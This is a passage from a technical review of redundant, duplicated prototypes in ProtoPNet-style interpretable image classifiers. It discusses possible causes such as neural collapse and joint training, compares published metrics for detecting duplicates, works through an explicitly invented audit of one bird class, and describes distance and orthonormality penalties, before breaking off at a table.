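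The third premise is sound for ProtoPNet because projection places every prototype on a latent patch, so if all the patches of a class were identical, its prototypes would be too. The second premise is weak because Papyan and colleagues measured one vector per image, and in a ResNet or DenseNet that vector is an average over the grid of patches. The averages can be identical even when the patches differ. Suppose every woodpecker photograph has one head patch, (1, 0), and one wing patch, (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) for every photograph, so the class has collapsed completely at the level of images, but its head and wing patches are at right angles.

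In general, the variation among all the patches of a class has two parts:

$$\Sigma_{\text{patches}} = \Sigma_{\text{between images}} + \Sigma_{\text{within images}}$$

The between-images term is the covariance of the photographs' average patches, and the within-images term is the average covariance of the patches inside one photograph. For a network that averages its grid, neural collapse means the between-images term goes to zero. Jia and colleagues' argument holds only if the within-images term, which measures differences between patches such as a head and a wing, also goes to zero.

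ProtoPNet's last layer receives a list of 2,000 similarity scores rather than an average of its grid. This list is the closest counterpart to the final vector that Papyan and colleagues studied. If the lists collapsed, every woodpecker photograph would get the same scores, perhaps 6 for the head and 4 for the wing, but the prototypes could still be distinct. ProtoPNet also holds its last layer fixed during the main stage of training, whereas the networks in the original study trained all their layers together.

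At least one ProtoPNet class, the red-bellied woodpecker, did not reach the predicted limit of ten identical prototypes. Identical prototypes would have had identical scores, but the three scores in the earlier table all differ. Some of the prototypes may still have moved closer together.

Other research on neural collapse partly supports Jia and colleagues. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker and Onal (2023) found some collapse in most hidden layers, not just in the final vector, and usually more in the deeper layers. But even if the entire grid, read as one long vector, became identical for all photographs of a class, patches in different positions could still differ from each other.

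In *Feature Collapse*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023) distinguish neural collapse from the case in which parts of an input that play the same role, such as two patches of grass, get the same representation. In one experiment, they divided 1,200 words among three concepts and trained a small network to recognise 1,000 classes of sentence, each defined by a sequence of 15 concepts. The network's representations of the words formed three tight clusters, one per concept, and it classified every test sentence correctly. They also proved that such clusters form in an idealised version of the task with unlimited data.

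For birds, the theory seems to predict a cluster of heads and a cluster of wings, rather than one point per class. But the network studied had separate weights for each position in the sentence, so it had to distinguish which concept appeared where. ProtoPNet ignores position and adds up the matches it finds. If a woodpecker's head and wing each identify the species, they arguably play the same role and could merge. The theory doesn't settle whether this happens in prototype networks, but it suggests a more plausible way for patches to become identical than neural collapse of whole images.

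Real networks also typically do not reach exact collapse, partly because their deep layers can rearrange the features they receive only to a limited extent, as Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) note in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the pattern on training images but shows that it does not hold on test images for a ResNet-18. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further and concludes that deep networks' features do not support the hypothesis. Papyan and colleagues trained without data augmentation, whereas Chen and colleagues used it, so even the assumption that a ProtoPNet reaches the late phase of training needs checking. Neural collapse may make duplicate prototypes more likely, but nobody has shown that it makes them inevitable.

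### Collapse in clustering without labels

Research on clustering asks a related question, namely which losses let prototypes merge. Cirrincione (2026), in *DDCL*, compares two losses for grouping unlabelled data. Each data point $z$ has an assignment $q_j$ to every prototype $p_j$. The assignments are positive, add up to 1 and are larger for nearer prototypes, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how evenly they spread. The losses are

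$$L_{\text{OLS}} = \Big\lVert z - \sum_j q_j p_j \Big\rVert^2, \qquad L_q = \sum_j q_j \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{OLS}}$ measures the distance from the data point to a weighted average of the prototypes, while $L_q$ averages the squared distances to the individual prototypes. $L_q$ equals $L_{\text{OLS}}$ plus the weighted variance of the prototypes. Cirrincione concludes that merged prototypes are stable under $L_{\text{OLS}}$ and unstable under $L_q$, and that $L_q$ therefore prevents collapse without an extra penalty.

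The proof for $L_q$ has a sign problem. It holds the assignments fixed, moves two merged prototypes slightly apart and treats the difference between their gradients as a force that separates them. But gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this difference brings them back together. For example, with a single data point at 0 and equal assignments, $L_q$ is 1 for prototypes at −1 and 1, and 0 for two prototypes at 0. $L_{\text{OLS}}$ is 0 in both cases.

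A pair can separate because the assignments change as the prototypes move. A prototype slightly to the right is assigned a larger share of the data on the right, which pulls it further right. Suppose two prototypes are at the average of the data, and assignments are recomputed at each step but treated as constants in the gradient. A short calculation shows that $L_q$ separates them when the temperature $T$ is below twice the data's variance in the direction of separation. $L_{\text{OLS}}$ separates them at any temperature, so the claimed contrast does not hold in this case.

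The experiments are not enough to support the argument, because the paper describes their results inconsistently. On 300 points in two dimensions, with ten runs at each of three temperatures, Cirrincione reports no collapse under $L_q$, and collapse in every run under $L_{\text{OLS}}$ at the highest temperature. According to the text, the separation under $L_{\text{OLS}}$ falls to zero, but according to the figure caption it diverges.

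In clustering, two copies of a prototype must divide the data between them, which can push them apart. ProtoPNet's cross-entropy loss instead counts each copy in full for every photograph. Only the Clst and Sep terms make prototypes compete for photographs, and neither term rewards them for covering different parts.

### Collapse when features and prototypes train together

Stronger experimental evidence comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues, 2025) examined methods in which the network learns to match altered versions of the same picture to the same prototypes. The study counted two prototypes as the same if the angle between them was less than about 13 degrees. DINO, a widely used method, ended up with only 908 unique prototypes out of 60,000.

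Arteaga and colleagues attribute near-duplicate prototypes to training the network and the prototypes on one shared loss. Moving the prototypes together can make the matching task easier without improving the features. To test this explanation, they updated the prototypes of another method, CARP, separately from the network, by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the network's features. Ordinary CARP kept 10.8% of its prototypes unique, while the separated version kept all of them unique, even when the required angle between prototypes was 60 degrees.

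This is good evidence that joint training matters, but the new procedure also softened the assignments and could restart the least-used prototype at random when another became dominant. The restart rule applied only when one of 65,536 prototypes held 30% of the total weight, so it was probably rarely triggered. Arteaga and colleagues report its effect on accuracy but not on the number of duplicates. Their proof that separately trained prototypes stay distinct assumes that the prototypes have different assignments, but two exact copies with the same spread and weight would have identical assignments.

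The amount of collapse also varies widely under joint training. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, has separate prototypes for patches and whole images. 15.9% of the patch prototypes had collapsed, compared with 98% of the image prototypes. ProtoPNet falls between these cases because it compares patches but is trained with one label per image.

Some of this also applies to classifiers trained with labels. ProtoPNet trains its backbone and prototypes together, and the gradient explanation for its duplicates matches what Arteaga and colleagues say about DINO, that merged prototypes receive identical updates and cannot separate again. The shortcut applies less easily. In self-supervised learning, the prototypes help define the targets that the network has to predict, so merging them makes the task easier. Merging prototypes in a classifier doesn't change the species label it has to predict. Separate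 training could also have a drawback in a classifier, since prototypes fitted to the most common patches might show sky or branches instead of the parts that identify a bird.

In methods without a safeguard, two-thirds of the prototypes had collapsed after only 10 of 100 passes through the training data. Prototypes can therefore merge early in training, without labels and without the late phase that neural collapse requires.

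### An experiment that could separate the explanations

One could test these explanations by saving a ProtoPNet at regular intervals during training and recording its training accuracy, the number of duplicate prototypes just before and after each projection, and how much patch features vary within each photograph. CUB-200-2011 includes part locations, so head patches can be compared directly with wing patches. This prevents varied backgrounds from hiding a collapse of the features within the bird. If neural collapse is the main cause, duplicates should multiply after training accuracy passes about 99.9%, as the head and wing features converge. If the gradient account is right, duplicates should appear earlier, while those features are still far apart.

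A second run with a frozen backbone would be an even more direct test. The patches could not converge during that run, so any new duplicates would have to come from the loss, the quota or projection. If duplicates appeared only when the backbone was trained, that would suggest joint training causes them, and the patch measurements would show whether the head and wing patches had converged as Jia and colleagues predict.

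## Measuring duplicates in a trained model

An auditor can look for duplicates in a trained model in four ways: by counting the training patches its prototypes came from, comparing the prototype vectors, comparing the regions they match in test images, or comparing how their similarity scores respond to different images. Counting patches and comparing vectors take seconds because they need only the stored prototypes, but they miss many duplicates. Comparing regions requires running the test images through the model, and comparing responses may require several runs. Each published score can be good even when the set of prototypes is poor.

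### Counting source patches

Projection gives every prototype an address. As *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) sets out, a projected prototype consists of a training photograph, a row and a column in that photograph's feature grid, and the vector found there. If the $m$ prototypes of a class have $u$ different addresses, then

$$\text{surplus prototypes} = m - u$$

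If the training software did not save the addresses, running projection again recovers them, because each prototype is at distance zero from its source.

This count needs no cut-off and finds the exact copies, of which there can be many. *ProtoX* (2022), which explains a game-playing program by comparing game states with stored ones, reports that projection often left significant repetition among its prototypes.

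The count misses every other kind of duplicate. Two neighbouring patches of one woodpecker's head have different addresses even though their pictures overlap. Counting distinct photographs too would reveal that pair, but not two woodpecker heads from different photographs. Some models pass both counts by design. Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, tested one such model, BRAIxProtoPNet++, which takes every prototype from a different training image. Its prototypes could all show the same kind of tissue and still have different addresses.

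Willard and colleagues turned a count of unique prototypes into a score, Prototype Sparsity. When each prototype is a single latent patch, their formula reduces to

$$\text{Prototype Sparsity} = \frac{\text{number of classes}}{\text{number of unique prototypes}}$$

A model with 2,000 unique prototypes for 200 species has a Prototype Sparsity score of 0.1. A model with 253, the number in one trained model, would score 0.79. If each species' ten prototypes collapsed onto one patch, 200 unique prototypes would remain and the model would score a perfect 1. The score therefore measures how short the explanations are, and an auditor can't use it to measure variety.

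### Comparing vectors

A class with ten prototypes has 45 pairs. For each pair, the auditor computes the Euclidean distance or the cosine distance,

$$d_{ij} = \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - \frac{p_i \cdot p_j}{\lVert p_i\rVert\,\lVert p_j\rVert}$$

and counts the pairs below a cut-off. This catches near-copies from different photographs.

In 2020, Nauta and colleagues counted identical and visually similar prototypes in a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone. They trained it on CUB-200-2011 with ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, and it reached an accuracy of 78.3%. Ten prototypes form 45 pairs per species, or 9,000 same-class pairs in total. The prototypes were identical in 63 pairs. Another 93 pairs, involving 164 different prototypes, met their cut-off for visual similarity, a distance below 0.15. Together these are 1.7% of the same-class pairs.

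That figure is easy to misread because it counts pairs, not prototypes. Ten copies in one class make 45 identical pairs but only nine surplus prototypes. Depending on how the copies cluster, 63 identical pairs could mean 16 to 63 surplus prototypes out of 2,000. The 164 prototypes with a visually similar partner make up 8.2% of the model's prototypes, which gives a better idea of how often a user would see one.

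The label "visually similar" also overstates what was measured, because Nauta and colleagues applied the cut-off to vectors and did not ask people to rate the pictures. Inspection by eye can give a much higher count. The five western grebe prototypes that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues identified as necks form 10 of that class's 45 pairs, or 22%. They examined a different trained model and chose the class as an example, so this percentage is not directly comparable with Nauta and colleagues' figure. Still, the gap fits the hypothesis in *ProtoPShare* that prototypes with the same meaning can lie far apart, which is why that method compares prototypes by their responses to images instead of by their vectors.

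An average distance between prototypes is a worse summary of duplication than a count of near-duplicate pairs. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, define one such average, the mean cosine distance between the prototypes of a class. Suppose a class has ten prototypes, two of them identical and all other pairs at right angles. The identical pair has distance 0 and the other 44 pairs have distance 1, so the average is 44/45, or about 0.98. Without the duplicate it would be 1, so the average barely changes even though one prototype in ten is redundant. The smallest distance in each class, or the number of pairs below the cut-off, would reveal the duplicate.

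A distance cut-off for duplicates does not carry over from one model to another, because the scale of the distances depends on the backbone and the length of the vectors. An auditor can choose a cut-off by sorting the prototype pairs from closest to farthest and viewing their images until the pairs no longer look alike. The check is useless for models with orthonormal prototypes, because the cosine distance between any two prototypes is 1 by construction.

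### Comparing regions on test images

The simplest way to compare regions is to see where each activation map peaks. Carretero and colleagues do this with a score called Spatial Prototype Collapse (SPC). If the $m$ prototypes of an image's correct class peak at $u$ different cells of the feature grid, then

$$\text{SPC} = 1 - \frac{u - 1}{m - 1}$$

The score is 0 if all the peaks are in different cells and 1 if they are all in the same cell. Five prototypes that peak in two cells score 0.75. Carretero and colleagues average the score over the test images and report it as a percentage.

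Switching off the competition in OPAL raised SPC from 1.7% to 77.3% on CUB-200-2011. Across the five datasets tested, SPC was between 72.1% and 93.6% without competition and never above 4.9% with it. Comparing vectors would not have revealed a problem in either version, since both have orthonormal prototypes.

SPC needs no labelled parts, but it treats neighbouring cells as completely different. On a 224-by-224-pixel image with a 7-by-7 grid, peaks in adjacent cells are only 32 pixels apart. A class would get a perfect score of 0 if its prototypes peaked in separate cells clustered around the eye, or on five different patches of water. OPAL's low score shows that its competition mechanism works as intended, but not that its prototypes show useful parts.

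### The Distinctiveness Score

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, measure overlap by degree. For a test image $x$, they enlarge the activation maps of the correct class's $K$ prototypes to the size of the image and draw a box of fixed size around each peak. Writing $R_k(x)$ for the box of prototype $k$, they average the intersection over union (IoU) of all pairs of boxes, then average over the test set $X$ and subtract from one:

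$$O(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l}\text{IoU}\big(R_k(x), R_l(x)\big), \qquad \text{Distinctiveness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} O(x)$$

If two of three equal-sized boxes coincide and the third does not overlap them, the coinciding pair has an IoU of 1 and the other two pairs have an IoU of 0. The average overlap is therefore 1/3, and the Distinctiveness is 0.67.

Because the score averages over pairs, it can be fairly high even for a class with many repeats. If a grebe's five neck boxes coincided and its other five boxes overlapped no other box, 10 of the 45 pairs would overlap completely. The class would score 0.78, even though four of its ten prototypes add no new region.

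Zhu and colleagues compared six models on CUB-200-2011 with this score. The table gives their results as percentages, with the vision transformer DINOv2 ViT-B as the backbone. The transformer cuts the image into squares and computes a vector for each, and these vectors serve as the latent patches. TesNet pushes the prototypes of a class towards right angles with one another, and EvalProtoPNet builds on TesNet. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes. In Zhu and colleagues' own model, each prototype is the average of a cluster of patches.

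| Model | Distinctiveness, 3 prototypes per class | Distinctiveness, 5 per class | Accuracy, 5 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 5.9 | 10.3 | 88.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 5.8 | 12.0 | 88.2 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 25.7 | 72.1 | 90.1 |
| TesNet | 41.2 | 81.9 | 90.4 |
| ProtoPool | 87.6 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 86.4 | 94.5 | 90.8 |

With five prototypes per class, ProtoPNet's boxes overlapped by 88% on average, so each explanation highlighted nearly the same place five times. Its accuracy was still within 3 percentage points of the best model's.

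The Distinctiveness Score depends heavily on the number of prototypes per class. TesNet's score rose from 41.2% to 81.9% when it had five prototypes per class instead of three. It also rose on the two other backbones in the study, from 27.8% to 81.2% and from 58.9% to 81.9%, so a single lucky training run is an unlikely explanation. The score is an average over pairs of prototypes, so adding prototypes does not automatically raise it. The larger models must therefore have spread theirs out more. The number of prototypes can also change how models rank. With three per class, ProtoPool scored slightly higher than the model of Zhu and colleagues. A Distinctiveness Score is hard to interpret without the number of prototypes and the size of the boxes, since smaller boxes overlap less.

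The 12.0% also may not apply to ProtoPNet in general. Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPNet for convolutional backbones. In Zhu and colleagues' example images, its strongest matches were mostly outside the bird when it used a vision transformer.

### What a high Distinctiveness Score can hide

Prototypes that match nothing in particular can still get a high Distinctiveness score. If every prototype peaks at a random cell of a 7-by-7 grid and the boxes are a quarter as wide and high as the image, the expected score is about 0.95, according to a short calculation that ignores the image's edges. With boxes half as wide and high as the image, it is about 0.87. Good prototypes and random ones can therefore both be expected to score above 0.9.

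An experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes close to this case. They normally remove background patches before clustering the rest into prototypes. When they left the background in, Distinctiveness was still 92.7%, but accuracy was only 64.3%. ProtoPool's 89.6% calls for similar caution, because only 29% of its prototypes passed a consistency test. That test, from *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), requires a prototype to match the same body part in most images of its class.

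Zhu and colleagues recognised that background prototypes could score well and added a Comprehensiveness Score. They rescale each activation map to run from 0 to 1 and keep the area above a threshold as a mask $\hat{M}_k(x)$. They then compare the union of these masks with $M_x$, the true outline of the object:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\text{IoU}\Big(M_x,\ \bigcup_{k=1}^{K}\hat{M}_k(x)\Big)$$

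Prototypes scattered over the sky get a low score because their masks do not cover the bird. ProtoPNet scored very low, TesNet scored highest among the earlier models, and the model by Zhu and colleagues scored well above both.

Comprehensiveness has the opposite weakness. Five identical prototypes that each light up the whole bird and nothing else would score a perfect 1, while five small, precise prototypes on the eye, beak, wing bar, foot and tail tip would score badly because together they cover little of the bird. Reporting both scores rules out the identical prototypes, whose Distinctiveness is 0, but not five prototypes that all light up the whole bird and peak at different points on it. Those would do well on both, because Distinctiveness uses only the peak of each map and Comprehensiveness uses only the union of the areas.

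### Comparing only the prototypes a user sees

An explanation usually shows only a few matches, so Schlinge and colleagues compared the five prototypes with the highest scores in each test image. Besides the cosine distance, they used two measures of location. The first is the number of grid rows plus columns between two peaks. The second is one minus the IoU of the areas where each rescaled map exceeds 0.5. *ProtoMask* (2025) adopts the same rule for choosing which prototypes to compare.

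Measuring variety among only the top five prototypes misses duplicates further down the list, although they still add points to the class total. If a grebe's five neck prototypes had the five highest scores, the measured variety would be close to zero, which is accurate for a user who sees only those rows.

The distance between peaks is the weaker of the two location measures because it keeps rising as the peaks move apart. On a 7-by-7 grid, a beak and an eye in neighbouring cells are 1 step apart, while two patches of sky in opposite corners are 12 steps apart. The overlap of areas does not have this problem, because any two areas that do not overlap get the same score, however far apart they are.

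Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets, all with a ResNet-50 backbone. PIP-Net treats each channel of the backbone's output as a prototype, rather than using separate prototype vectors, and makes the channels compete at every location. ProtoPNet's prototypes had similar vectors and matched similar locations, and ProtoPool's results were much the same. PIP-Net separated its prototypes almost perfectly by location. The charts of these results are scaled to the range of each measure, so the ranking is clear but the size of the gaps is hard to judge.

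They also tested ProtoPNet with its automatic pruning of background prototypes, which reduced the number of prototypes on CUB-200-2011 from 2,000 to about 1,892. The variety scores hardly changed. That makes sense, because five copies of a distinctive neck all have nearest patches from the right species, so this kind of pruning doesn't remove them.

The ProtoPool result conflicts with the table above, where ProtoPool was one of the most distinct models. The studies used different backbones and numbers of prototypes, and Schlinge and colleagues looked only at the top five. Their models were also 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and they attribute this mainly to shorter prototype vectors and the way they handled uneven class sizes. A published score for a type of model can't replace measuring the specific model being used.

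### Scores that use labelled parts

If a dataset has labelled parts, the auditor can also check what the regions contain. Pathak and colleagues did this with mammograms in which the abnormalities have labels. They call a prototype relevant if, in any of the training images it matches best, its patch overlaps the centre of an abnormality. Each relevant prototype then gets the category that is most common among its patches. If $R$ relevant prototypes represent $U$ of the $T$ categories in the dataset, then

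$$\text{Uniqueness} = \frac{U}{R}, \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{U}{T}$$

If a model's eight relevant prototypes represent four of ten categories, its Uniqueness is 0.5 and its Coverage is 0.4. Pathak and colleagues warn against reporting Uniqueness alone, because a model with a single relevant prototype gets the maximum score of 1. They tested ProtoPNet, BRAIxProtoPNet++ and PIP-Net and concluded that the models still needed to learn more varied prototypes.

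In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright define two measures for birds. They assign a prototype to a body part if its activated area covers more than 20% of that part, so one prototype can belong to several parts. Their Coverage combines precision, the share of prototypes assigned to at least one part, with recall, the share of parts that have at least one prototype:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

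Despite the shared name, this is a different quantity from the Coverage of Pathak and colleagues, which corresponds only to the recall. The second measure is

$$\text{Diversity} = 1 - \frac{\text{redundancy} + \text{imbalance}}{2}$$

Redundancy is the average IoU between prototypes assigned to the same part. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient of the number of prototypes per part. It is 0 if every part has the same number of prototypes and close to 1 if one part has nearly all of them.

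The table gives Lin and Wright's results on CUB-200-2011 with a DenseNet-161 backbone. PixPNet ties each prototype to specific pixels. DAPL is their own model, which they also trained with a penalty for matching the background.

| Model | Diversity | Coverage | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.7 |
| DAPL with background penalty | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.7 |
| DAPL | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.6 |
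| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.1 |

PixPNet has the best Diversity and the worst Coverage, which is possible because Diversity does not count prototypes that are not on a part. Three invented classes, each with ten prototypes and 15 labelled parts, show how far the two scores can diverge.

| Invented class | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten prototypes on ten different parts | 0.80 | 0.83 |
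| Three on different parts, seven on background | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Ten identical prototypes covering the whole bird | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The class with seven background prototypes has no two prototypes on the same part, so its redundancy is 0. Its imbalance is 0.8, which gives a Diversity of 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.60. The ten identical prototypes have the maximum redundancy of 1, but every part has ten of them, so the imbalance is 0 and the Diversity is 0.50. Both poor classes have a higher Diversity than any real model in the comparison. The identical prototypes also have perfect Coverage, so they would rank above every trained model even on the two measures together. An auditor should report redundancy and imbalance separately, because the redundancy of 1 would reveal the copies.

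Lin and Wright's own results on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated face videos, show the same weakness. In the ProtoPNet class they illustrate, eight of ten prototypes fell on the background and two on the cheeks. But ProtoPNet's Diversity on the dataset was 0.312, higher than the 0.294 of one version of DAPL. The Diversity of DAPL with the background penalty is 0.318 in their table and 0.442 in their text, so comparisons with that version are unreliable.

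Nauta and colleagues counted redundant pairs of prototypes in 2020, Pathak and colleagues defined Uniqueness and Coverage in 2024, and Zhu and colleagues and Schlinge and colleagues each published measures of overlap in 2025. Lin and Wright are therefore incorrect when they write of earlier evaluation metrics that "None directly assess prototype redundancy and semantic coverage." They add a way to combine the overlap within a part with the balance between parts.

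### Comparing responses

Two prototypes can match the same region for different reasons, so the most demanding check tests what makes their scores change. In a simple version that needs no altered images, the auditor computes the correlation between the two prototypes' similarity scores across all test photographs of their class. If the scores rise and fall together, the second prototype adds little. Including other species would inflate the correlation, because any two woodpecker prototypes score higher on woodpeckers than on gulls. CUB-200-2011 has only about 29 test photographs per species, so the estimate is rough. A measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.16 to 0.73.

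A high correlation does not prove that two prototypes show the same thing. A head prototype and a wing prototype may both score high in sharp photographs and low in blurred ones. The check is most useful for pairs that already share a region.

The test with altered photographs that Nauta and colleagues applied to the white pelican prototypes gives a more detailed comparison. For prototype $j$, photograph $k$ and altered property $i$ (hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture), the drop in the similarity score at the same location is

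$$\phi_{\text{local}}^{i,j,k} = g_{j,k} - \hat{g}_{i,j,k}$$

Here $g$ is the score on the original photograph and $\hat{g}$ the score on the altered one. To describe a prototype in general, they averaged these drops over all training photographs, weighting each photograph by its original score:

$$\phi_{\text{global}}^{i,j} = \frac{\sum_k \phi_{\text{local}}^{i,j,k}\; g_{j,k}}{\sum_k g_{j,k}}$$

Without the weighting, photographs that lack the part would make the property seem unimportant, because their scores are low both before and after the change. They also tuned the five alterations so that each moved the latent patches by the same average distance. Otherwise, a strong change of hue and a faint change of texture would have made every prototype seem to depend on colour. With 5,994 training photographs, the procedure takes about 36,000 passes through the network, one for each original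 and each altered version.

Each prototype then has five numbers, and the distance between two prototypes' sets of numbers measures how differently the prototypes respond. This distance was small for most of the 93 visually similar pairs, whose prototypes depended on colour, shape and texture to much the same degree. It was around 0.7 for the few pairs whose prototypes complemented each other.

The agreement results partly from selecting pairs whose vectors were close, since close vectors have similar distances to every patch, altered or not. A stronger test would start from pairs that people judged to look alike.

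The five numbers also don't show which value of a property the prototype responds to most strongly. A prototype for red feet and one for a yellow wing stripe could both depend almost entirely on hue and so have identical lists of numbers. A difference between two lists is good evidence that the prototypes are distinct, but identical lists are weak evidence that they are duplicates unless the prototypes also match the same region.

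### An invented audit of one class

The class and numbers in this example are invented. A ProtoPNet with a 7-by-7 grid has ten prototypes for a species of waterbird, and the auditor has chosen a distance cut-off of 0.15.

| Prototype | Source photograph | Row, column | Picture shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2, 4 | neck |
| 2 | 4 | 2, 4 | neck |
| 3 | 4 | 3, 4 | neck |
| 4 | 11 | 3, 3 | neck |
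| 5 | 19 | 2, 5 | neck |
| 6 | 7 | 5, 3 | wing |
| 7 | 22 | 4, 4 | wing |
| 8 | 9 | 1, 4 | head |
| 9 | 15 | 7, 1 | water |
| 10 | 27 | 6, 7 | water |

**Source patches.** The ten prototypes have nine different addresses, because 1 and 2 come from the same patch. One prototype is surplus.

The vectors of prototypes 1 to 4 all lie within 0.15 of each other, so the six pairs they form are below the cut-off. The next closest pair is 6 and 7, at 0.35. By this check, the class has seven distinct prototypes, with the group of four counted as one and six others.

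**Regions.** On the test photographs, the five neck boxes coincide, the two wing boxes coincide, and no other pair overlaps. This gives 10 + 1 = 11 overlapping pairs out of 45, so Distinctiveness is 1 − 11/45 = 0.76. The maps peak at five different cells, so SPC is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56. The bird fills 20 cells of the grid, and the prototypes' masks together cover 10 of them plus 4 cells of water, so Comprehensiveness is 10/(20 + 4) = 0.42.

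**Labelled parts.** Eight prototypes lie on the bird and cover 3 of its 15 labelled parts. With a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.2, Lin and Wright's Coverage is 0.32. The imbalance is 0.87. Lin and Wright's formula for redundancy doesn't specify which parts to average over. If the average includes all 15, the two parts with coinciding prototypes give a redundancy of 2/15 = 0.13, and Diversity is 0.50. If the average includes only parts with at least two prototypes, redundancy is 1 and Diversity is 0.07. ProtoPNet's published Diversity of 0.152 is too low for an average over all 15 parts, at least if each class is scored separately, so Lin and Wright probably used the narrower average. The auditor should state which average the report uses.

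**Responses.** The scores of prototypes 1 to 4 correlate above 0.95 with each other across the species' test photographs, and all four depend mainly on shape. Prototype 5's score has a correlation of only 0.2 with theirs and drops sharply when the hue changes. It matches the colour of the neck and is worth keeping and labelling as a neck-colour prototype. The wing prototypes, 6 and 7, have a correlation of 0.95 and depend on the same properties, so they are duplicates that the vector check missed.

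Suppose each of the ten prototypes adds 4 points to the score for a photograph. The model's own explanation would list ten matches worth 40 points. If we group the prototypes by what the audit found, the shape of the neck accounts for 16 points, the wing for 8, the water for 8, the colour of the neck for 4 and the head for 4. The score is therefore based on four distinct features of the bird and on the water, which contributes a fifth of the points.

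## Adding a penalty for similar prototypes

ProtoPNet's loss never compares two prototypes of the same class, so the most direct remedy is to add a term that does:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep} + \lambda R$$

Here $R$ grows as prototypes become more alike, and $\lambda$ sets its weight in the loss. The penalty is soft because training can still produce similar prototypes if they lower the rest of the loss by more than they raise the penalty. Published versions of $R$ measure similarity by the distance between prototypes, the angle between them, or the overlap of their activation maps.

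### Penalties on distance

A minimum-distance penalty charges for every pair of prototypes closer together than a chosen margin $\mu$:

$$R_{\text{dist}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\ \mu - \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert\big)^2$$

Pairs farther apart than the margin add nothing to the penalty. For example, suppose a model has three prototypes of length one. Two show a woodpecker's head and have a cosine of 0.95, and the third shows a wing and has a cosine of 0.10 with each head. The distance between two vectors of length one with cosine $c$ is $\sqrt{2-2c}$, so the heads are 0.316 apart and the wing is 1.342 from each of them. With a margin of 1, only the two heads contribute to the penalty, which is $(1 - 0.316)^2$, or about 0.47.

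Penalties of this kind appeared early in text classifiers. ProSeNet, which classifies short texts by comparing them with stored ones, has a similar term. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, introduced ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence of a review to the nearest of 200 prototype sentences. Its penalty depends only on $d_{\min}$, the distance between the two closest prototypes in the whole model:

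$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mu - d_{\min})}}$$

In the woodpecker example, the penalty is 0.66 with a margin of 1. Only the closest pair counts, so each training step separates one pair, and a model with fifty duplicates needs many steps to separate them all. With Hong and colleagues' settings, the penalty falls gradually, from 0.73 at distance 0 to 0.50 at the margin and 0.27 at distance 2. It therefore keeps pushing prototypes apart well beyond the margin, although they describe it as dropping to zero once the prototypes are far enough apart.

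### Penalties on angle

The orthonormality penalty pushes the prototypes of a class towards length one and towards right angles with each other. If the rows of a matrix $P$ are the prototypes of one class, then $PP^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair. For orthonormal prototypes this is the identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty adds up the squares of all the differences:

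$$R_{\text{orth}} = \lVert PP^\top - I \rVert^2$$

For the three woodpecker prototypes,

$$PP^\top - I = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.95 & 0.10\\ 0.95 & 0 & 0.10\\ 0.10 & 0.10 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the squares sum to 2 × (0.9025 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.845. The two heads account for 98% of this. The wing contributes a little, because this penalty has no margin and reaches zero only at exact right angles.

A third version, in *MedFormer-UR* (Sibhai, Alkhateeb and Ahmed, 2026), penalises the cosines directly. It averages $|c|^q$ over pairs of prototypes, where $c$ is the cosine between the two prototypes and $q$ is a setting. For prototypes of length one, $q = 2$ gives the orthonormality penalty on a different scale. With $q = 1$, the woodpecker example gives 1.15 / 3 = 0.38. The heads account for only 83% of this, so more of the penalty comes from pairs that are already distinct than with $q = 2$.

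### What the gradients do to near-copies

The gradient of the distance penalty with respect to $p_i$, for one pair closer than the margin, is

$$-2\,(\mu - d)\,\frac{p_i - p_j}{d}, \qquad d = \lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

Gradient descent therefore moves $p_i$ directly away from $p_j$, and moves it farther the closer they are. The gradient of the orthonormality penalty is $4(PP^\top - I)P$. The row for the first woodpecker head is $3.8\,p_2 + 0.4\,p_3$, so training moves it away from the other head and slightly away from the wing. But the two heads point in nearly the same direction, so most of this movement shortens the vector instead of turning it. In models that rescale every prototype to length one, only the turning has an effect.

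The table shows how fast each penalty falls, per radian, as one prototype of a pair rotates away from the other. Both prototypes have length 1, and the distance penalty has a margin of 1.

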